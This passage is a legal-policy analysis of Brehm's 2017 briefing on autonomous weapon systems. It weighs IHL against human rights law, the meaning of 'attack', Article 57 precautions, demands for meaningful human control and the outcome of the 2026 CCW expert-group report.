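In Brehm's first two answers, the absence of people counts against the existence of a war but does not free the state from human rights duties abroad. These positions seem opposed, but they don't strictly contradict each other. War depends on what a state intends, while jurisdiction depends on its power over someone, which it can have without intending harm.

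Brehm also argues on policy grounds that states must not evade their treaty duties by introducing a weapon that reduces human control over each use of force. This is convincing where those duties would have applied had soldiers done the same job. If the Dutch army had replaced the men at its checkpoint with a sentry gun, it would be perverse to release the Netherlands from those duties. The European Court of Human Rights reasoned similarly in 2025 when it treated the separatists in eastern Ukraine as organs of Russia, because states could otherwise avoid their obligations by acting through entities whose independence was "purely fictitious". That passage supports Brehm only by analogy, because it concerns whose acts count as Russia's, which is a separate question from jurisdiction.

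The reason is much weaker for long-range strikes. Under *Banković*, a state that sent a pilot to bomb people abroad had no obligations to them under the Convention, so it avoids none by sending an AWS instead. Protecting those victims requires arguing that *Banković* was wrong, and that argument is about as strong when a pilot carries out the strike as when an AWS does.

The answers also depend on each other in practice. If there is no war, human rights law governs the shot at the foreign soldier. But if the treaty does not apply across the border, his family can rely only on customary law and quite possibly has no court to hear their claim.

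### The power plant and the base

Armies also guard prisons and run checkpoints during a war, so not every shot they fire is part of the fighting. The conduct-of-hostilities rules cover only violence meant to support one party to the conflict by harming another, a link lawyers call the belligerent nexus. Without that link, the law-enforcement rules continue to apply. Even where the link exists, human rights law still applies to some extent. According to Khachatryan, the European Court of Human Rights held in 2025 that IHL never completely excludes the European Convention on Human Rights.

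If someone switches on a sentry gun at a power plant in a country at war to keep out trespassers, Brehm does not presume that its shots are part of the war, so each one needs the justification that a police officer would need. If the army then moves the gun to a base under attack and an officer activates it to fight the attackers, she presumes that the shots that follow are part of the war, so the gun may fire at enemy soldiers simply because they are enemy soldiers.

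The case is harder if enemy commandos raid the power plant. Brehm argues that people can use the gun as a means of warfare only if they control it closely enough. She borrows this from the *Tallinn Manual*, an expert study of the law on cyber warfare, which says that an object is a means of warfare only if it is under an attacker's control. The internet, for example, does not qualify merely because it connects an attacker's computer to the target. A guard who recognizes the commandos could therefore turn the gun against them as enemies, but the software could not make that change by itself. The result is a little odd, since the same commando has more legal protection from a gun that someone switched on for a different reason. The argument also depends on a guard being there to recognize him.

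The scholars Alexander Leveringhaus and Gilles Giacca discussed programming autonomous weapons to follow human rights law, as the stricter body of rules, wherever it was unclear which law applied. Brehm doubts that engineers can encode whole bodies of law, and human rights law is not stricter on every point. Leveringhaus and Giacca also discussed deploying such weapons only where the applicable law is clear, but then someone has to notice when it stops being clear.

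### What counts as one attack

IHL's targeting rules apply at the base. Most lawyers apply them to each "attack", which the 1977 Additional Protocol defines as an act of violence against the adversary. If an officer switches on a gun at dusk and it fires six times before dawn, that may count as one attack or six.

The narrow reading comes from the law on mines. The Protocol's drafters reportedly thought that an attack occurs whenever a mine directly endangers someone. By that standard, an attack could occur every time an AWS selects a target, or even detects one. People would have to apply the rules each time, which Brehm thinks would leave little or no room for autonomy. On the wide reading, the attack begins when the officer activates the gun, and it is directed at everything that fits the gun's settings. One assessment at dusk then covers the whole night, although the officer cannot know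 how many times the gun will fire, or at whom.

The choice can determine whether a particular shot is lawful. Suppose the fourth shot could be expected to kill a family of five to stop one scout, while the other five shots help repel an assault and endanger no civilians. On the narrow reading, the fourth shot is a separate attack and almost certainly disproportionate. On the wide reading, the officer weighs the civilian deaths expected over the whole night against the survival of the base, so the family's deaths may not make the attack disproportionate.

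Several states, including the United Kingdom, declared when they ratified the Protocol that an attack could be considered as a whole. Brehm does not reject this, but she insists that an attack have boundaries in space and time that allow people to apply the rules. She doesn't say how wide those boundaries may be.

In war, there is limited room for targeting by category. If an autonomous gun covers a small area for a short time, its users can arguably presume that anything with the shape and heat signature of an enemy tank is a lawful target. The presumption weakens as the area and time grow. It is far weaker for people, because a soldier may be surrendering or wounded, and a civilian can lawfully be attacked only while taking a direct part in the fighting. A heat camera that detects human shapes cannot establish any of this. In the 1970s, states also rejected a proposal to list lawful targets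 by category and chose a definition that depends on the circumstances at the time. An army could therefore justify an autonomous weapon against vehicles much more easily than one against people on foot.

### Judgement in advance or throughout

Article 57 of the Protocol bears on whether an officer who has set the gun's limits may then leave it to run. It requires "constant care" to spare civilians. Attackers must take all feasible precautions, and they must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

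Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, two American specialists in the law of war, argued in 2013 that people could exercise much of this judgement beforehand. Brehm reports their view that software could adjust a preset limit on civilian damage to suit the situation, and that algorithms might one day "precisely meter doubt" about a target. She places them among the writers who ask whether an AWS would wrongly kill fewer people overall than a system under human control. Schmitt and Thurnher treat a tank formation in a remote desert and warships far from shipping routes as easy cases, but accept that the weapon needs limits of area and time even there.

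In *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2014), Anderson, Reisner (a former head of the Israeli army's international law department) and Waxman likewise think that the main question is how well such systems work. They call a ban misguided and argue that speed can protect civilians, because a shorter delay between identifying a target and firing leaves less time for someone to move into the line of fire. In Libya in 2011, NATO's manned aircraft were reportedly too slow to target fast-moving vehicles accurately in a city, and the alliance asked the United States for armed drones.

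Their examples support a narrower conclusion. The drones in Libya had human operators. The existing systems that Anderson and colleagues name, such as Patriot and Iron Dome, shoot down missiles, which can't surrender, and people monitor the systems and can override them. Anderson and colleagues also acknowledged in 2014 that no weapon could yet assess whether someone was a civilian as part of its own targeting.

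Lieblich and Benvenisti object to settling targeting decisions in advance, even in combat. They conclude that human discretion has to continue during the attack, and that it is unlawful to leave the final decision to an algorithm that nobody can alter in real time. Peter Margulies, an American law professor, asks for less. His "dynamic diligence" requires limits on where and for how long the weapon operates independently, and frequent checks on its inputs, its outputs and how its operators interact with it, but it does not require a person to approve each target. Even the US *Law of War Manual* says that precautions, such as monitoring the weapon, may matter more with sophisticated autonomous functions.

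The wording of Article 57 favours continuing review, since it is hard to cancel an attack when something "becomes apparent" if nobody is watching. Schmitt and Thurnher's side could reply that the software might abort the attack. Alexander Velez-Green, who supports autonomous sentries in Korea, conceded that a supervisor would probably be too late to save the first civilians a sentry wrongly shot, but he still thought the weapon acceptable if it did more good than harm. That is a coherent moral position, but it is closer to how we regulate cars than to Article 57. The overall record is not the legal test, since an army with an excellent record still breaks the law if it launches one indiscriminate attack.

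An army could exploit the word "feasible" by saying that with nobody near the gun, nobody could have noticed the mistake. Brehm replies that a state cannot use ignorance as an excuse if it caused that ignorance by removing the people. Her objection to evasion is stronger here than it was for jurisdiction, because the duty of care already binds the army. The court reasoned similarly about flight MH17, the airliner that a missile brought down over eastern Ukraine in 2014. Khachatryan explains that, in the judges' view, even if the attackers mistook their target, it still matters whether they took all feasible precautions.

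Brehm's own standard for fighting is active human control over every individual attack, either continuous or at least frequent and periodic. Its strictness depends on what counts as an attack, which she leaves partly open. If a whole night's firing counts as one attack, an officer might check the gun only every ten minutes. If each two-second shot counts as an attack, the officer must control every shot. The right interval also depends on how quickly the situation can change. Ten minutes may be reasonable when the targets are tanks in an empty desert, but it is too long to protect a soldier who throws down his rifle to surrender.

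Someone must also notice when the rules of fighting no longer apply. Suppose the assault on the base fails and one attacker, out of ammunition, is hiding in a ditch surrounded by forty soldiers. In Brehm's view, the army now has enough control to arrest him, so the law-enforcement rules apply again and the gun may no longer fire at enemy soldiers as a class. Gloria Gaggioli and Robert Kolb also treat the feasibility of arrest as important. But many experts at a 2012 ICRC meeting thought the main test was the person's status, function or conduct, and most did not regard control over the area as decisive. On that view, the man may remain a lawful target until he surrenders or is too badly hurt to fight. Many specialists nevertheless recommend that in contentious situations soldiers escalate force step by step, according to the threat a person poses. Arkin, the roboticist who expects machines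 to behave better than soldiers, endorsed the same approach for robots.

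## What did the briefing recommend, and how has it been received?

When an army can arrest an attacker hiding in a ditch, someone has to notice that the rules have changed. That duty comes first among the demands that Brehm makes of people who use an AWS. Her key messages list the demands in four bullet points, the last of which combines two:

1. People must keep enough control to determine in time which legal rules govern the use of force, and adapt the operation accordingly.
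2. They must stay involved in algorithmic targeting, so that they can explain the reasoning behind a decision in the particular case.
3. Outside the conduct of hostilities, they must be continuously, actively and personally engaged in every use of force.
4. In the conduct of hostilities, they must exercise active control over every individual attack, either continuously or at least at frequent intervals.
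5. They must limit every attack in space and time, so that they can recognize changing circumstances and adjust.

None of these demands sets a performance standard for the weapon, so a manufacturer could not meet them by fitting a more accurate sensor. They also contain no figures for how often an officer must check a weapon or how large an area the officer can control.

The strictest demand concerns policing. If an officer must be personally engaged in every shot, the gun is hardly autonomous. In practice, the demand amounts to a ban on autonomous weapons in policing, except in rare cases such as Heyns's example of a hostage-taker.

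### The case for an explicit rule

Brehm derives all five demands from existing law, but she also recommends a new, explicit and formal legal requirement of meaningful human control over the use of force. She claims only that this requirement "can help" to safeguard human dignity and human rights.

Her reason is that practice can change what a rule means even if its text stays the same. She quotes a 2012 article on targeted killing by S. Krasmann, who warned that states may formally preserve established norms but fill them "with a radically different meaning". She also cites the scholars Kerr and Szilagyi, who add that a new technology can force people into new practices they may later see as necessary.

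For example, armies have a treaty duty to do everything feasible to spare civilians. If most armies left their sentry guns unattended for hours, lawyers might come to regard constant monitoring as infeasible. Civilians would then lose some protection even though the treaty's wording hadn't changed.

An explicit rule would make such a change harder to hide, because a government would have to argue openly that an unattended gun was under meaningful human control. It would not prevent the change, since "meaningful" is at least as open to interpretation as "feasible". Asking for a new rule also carries a risk, because a government that refuses to sign can argue that the request itself implies existing law does not already require such control.

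Brehm wants human rights law to shape the rule because she thinks IHL is too permissive towards new weapons. From a human rights perspective, she argues, a technology of violence is unacceptable if it reduces a state's capacity to protect life and dignity. She cites the African Commission, which wrote that states should consider new weapons technologies in war only if these strengthen the right to life of those affected. Autonomous weapons might pass that test if Arkin is right that robots would kill fewer people unlawfully. Brehm's version is harder to satisfy because it also covers dignity and how people decide to kill.

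### Citations of the briefing

The documented reception is modest. *Stepping back from the brink* (Sauer, 2021), an article in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, cites two pages of the study in a footnote. Those pages come from Brehm's chapter on what an autonomous weapon system is, and the neighbouring footnotes deal with definitions and arms control treaties, so the footnote is not an endorsement of her argument about human rights.

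Sauer agrees with Brehm's main recommendation, calling for a binding obligation to retain meaningful human control. He argues that the strategic and ethical risks of unrestrained autonomy outweigh its military benefits. Many of his sources concern accidental escalation and nuclear stability, which have little to do with the shooting of a migrant at a fence. Their agreement doesn't show that he took the recommendation from Brehm.

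Digital Watch, a website that follows digital policy, also lists a June 2018 summary of Brehm's study. The listing made the study easier for diplomats to find, but doesn't show that any of them used it. One footnote and one listing are too little evidence to measure the study's influence, and a full citation count might reveal more.

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) make a criticism that applies to Brehm, whether or not they had her in mind. They advise giving up the search for a single standard of human control. They think milder control may be enough for some defensive systems, such as those that shoot down incoming rockets, and for weapons in very limited environments. Brehm already sets different standards for policing and war, but in war she asks for active control over every attack, whether the target is a rocket or a person. She allows periodic checks, which makes the demand less strict,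 but a rocket may arrive before the first check.

### From control to a ban on targeting people

Brehm developed these ideas in *Targeting People*, a November 2019 policy note for the British disarmament group Article 36. She cites her 2017 briefing there for the point that using force is arguably illegal if it makes it impossible from the outset to investigate whether a killing was justified.

Her position had changed in two ways. The note deals with fighting in war and largely leaves policing aside, in keeping with the CCW's mandate. It also goes beyond requiring human control by calling for a ban on using AWS to target people.

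Brehm bases one argument on "signature strikes", drone attacks on groups of men who fit a pattern associated with terrorism but whose identities the attackers do not know. People are involved in every such strike, yet critics object that the patterns do not match the legal definition of a target. Brehm thinks the problem would be worse with an autonomous weapon system. If its sensors detected a man with a gun, that would not make him a lawful target, even in combination with his clothes, gestures and location.

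Brehm argues that if an army responded by clearing everyone else out of the area, anyone who remained would have to show that he was not a target, although the law requires the attacker to show that he is. She gives the example of medics, whom an army could make "machine-readable" so that its weapons would spare them. A medic without the right marking might then lose protection in practice, even though in law the Red Cross emblem only makes his protection visible and he is still protected without it. This is a good argument because it applies even if the technology works, since an army would be more tempted to rely on markings that worked well.

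She is too quick to dismiss Arkin's "ethical governor" as an imaginary technical fix, because engineers can test whether a program blocks the attacks it should. Her stronger objection is that a calculation is not a legal judgement, which is the premise of the 2017 study.

In the 2019 note, Brehm also applied the law of war to a human rights concern she had raised in 2017, discrimination by profiling. She relied on IHL's own prohibition of adverse distinction, which a weapon might breach if it treated civilian men of military age as more suspect than other civilians.

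In support of a ban, Brehm points to weapons that states have restricted specifically because of their use against people, including blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines. She does not think such a ban would be enough, partly because a weapon may attack vehicles and buildings as objects while people are inside. She says autonomous attacks on objects may be justifiable in limited circumstances, but does not define them.

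She also quotes a 2018 statement in which the ICRC suggested that ethical concerns might rule out anti-personnel autonomous weapons. Because the ICRC had raised the idea before her note appeared, its later support for a ban is not evidence that it followed her.

### The Human Rights Committee and the Red Cross

The UN Human Rights Committee adopted General Comment 36, its guidance on the right to life, in October 2018. It wrote that autonomous weapons lacking human compassion and judgement raise difficult questions, including who is legally responsible for their use. It said states should not develop or use them, in war or in peace, unless they have established that such use respects the right to life and other international law. Like Brehm, the committee addressed use outside war as well, but it did not describe the control that people must exercise over the weapons.

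The ICRC's May 2021 position was more specific, calling for bans on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those used against people, and for limits on the targets, duration, area and scale of other uses. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) supported human judgement and control and again proposed banning weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons".

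That wording would cover almost any sentry gun that fires by itself at people, and apparently also the system in Heyns's hostage case. One of the ICRC's reasons was that if armies develop such weapons, police forces may acquire them too, and police use would probably violate the rule that force must be a last resort. The ICRC's paper cites a UN human rights office briefing for this point, not Brehm's study.

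A ban on developing autonomous weapons would protect people at borders even if the treaty did not address policing, because manufacturers in member states could not lawfully develop the weapons for anyone.

### The CCW text of 2026

The CCW's expert group has met every year since its creation, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Its guiding principles of August 2018, quoted in ESIL's *Filling the Empty Box*, kept human responsibility for decisions to use lethal force. This was less than Brehm had asked for, because an officer can be responsible for a weapon he no longer controls. In 2023 states told the group to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to a 2025 United Nations document.

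The group adopted its final report by consensus at a meeting that ran into the early hours of 5 September 2026. The chair confirmed in a United Nations transcript that the official date is 4 September. UNODA lists the report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report from the talks affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, and it restricts systems that cannot comply. But Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes. The final text covers only international humanitarian law, whereas the draft covered all international law, and it omits the draft's references to ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Mexico had argued, according to a United Nations transcript, that explainability and traceability were among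 the foundations of meaningful human control.

The table compares the report with Brehm's demands.

| Brehm's demand (2017) | General Comment 36 (2018) | ICRC (2021 and 2026) | CCW report (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determine in time which law applies | No specific duty for users | No separate demand, but a warning about use in policing | Missing; covers IHL only |
| Be able to explain targeting decisions | Raises the question of legal responsibility | Supports explainability and traceability | Explicit references removed |
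| Engage personally in every use of force in policing | Covers peacetime, but sets no standard of control | Would ban autonomous weapons that target people | Missing |
| Actively control every attack in war | Mentions human judgement only | Supports human judgement and control, with practical measures | Weaker: human control and judgement, with their extent in dispute |
| Limit every attack in space and time | No specific limits | Would limit duration, area and scale | Partial: restricts systems that cannot comply with IHL |

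Dropping explainability is the clearest step back, because the July draft had included it. The omission of policing was more predictable, since the CCW regulates weapons of war. Even so, a reference to all applicable law would have reminded armies that human rights law also governs their checkpoints and prison camps.

The group's description of the weapons comes closer to Brehm's analysis. In a session before the adoption, the chair explained that the description depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. According to the United Nations transcript, it covers a weapon that chooses its own targets within a category, but not one sent against a particular formation that soldiers have identified. The description would seem to cover a sentry gun that can fire at anyone who enters its zone, and arguably also one whose automatic mode the maker has merely locked.

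### Why some states resist

The United States and Russia, among others, argue that existing law is sufficient. Britain took a similar view in 2016, saying it was confident that IHL could cope with automation as it had with earlier changes in military technology. Supporters of autonomy also see benefits for civilians. Christopher Korpela, a lieutenant colonel at the US military academy at West Point, told the 2017 talks that autonomous weapons could reduce collateral damage, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 5, No. 3*.

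The choice between "judgement" and "control" matters in practice. Since 2012, US policy has required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A pilot who fires a homing missile exercises judgement before the launch but may be unable to steer or recall the missile afterwards. Few people think this makes the missile unlawful, and manual steering might make it less accurate. This is a fair objection to any rule that equates control with steering. Brehm's rule doesn't equate the two, and a missile that flies for seconds towards a chosen target is already narrowly limited in space and time. Judgement alone would be too weak a standard for a sentry gun, because an officer could consider its use carefully months before it first fires.

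Human Rights Watch (2026) had asked the group to put "human" before both "control" and "judgment". The wording instead became "control and human judgment", which could leave room for control by software. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the earlier version but accepted the change because the text made clear that people exercise the control.

Turkey recorded a narrower reading before it joined the consensus. It said that the references to control and human judgement create no standard beyond existing IHL and do not require "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. It added that the report should not become the basis for a binding treaty, and that Turkey is not a party to the 1977 Protocol, which contains the duty of constant care.

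This is close to what Krasmann warned of, where the words stay in the text but a government declares that they require little. The conflict with Brehm is smaller than it looks, though, because her standard for war accepts frequent checks in place of constant control. Turkey also remains bound by the European Convention on Human Rights, under which it lost *Erol* and *Kakoulli*. If it put an autonomous gun on its border in peacetime, those judgments would apply whatever the CCW decides.

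According to Human Rights Watch, 76 states supported negotiations on a binding instrument by September, and 70 of them were parties to the CCW, a majority of its members. Stop Killer Robots published a higher count, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, in November, midway through the CCW's review conference. But the CCW works by consensus, so a majority cannot impose a treaty on the states building the weapons.

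*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reported that states meeting in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to open a path towards an international agreement on regulating autonomous weapons. Most favoured a legally binding agreement, but countries that have the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant.
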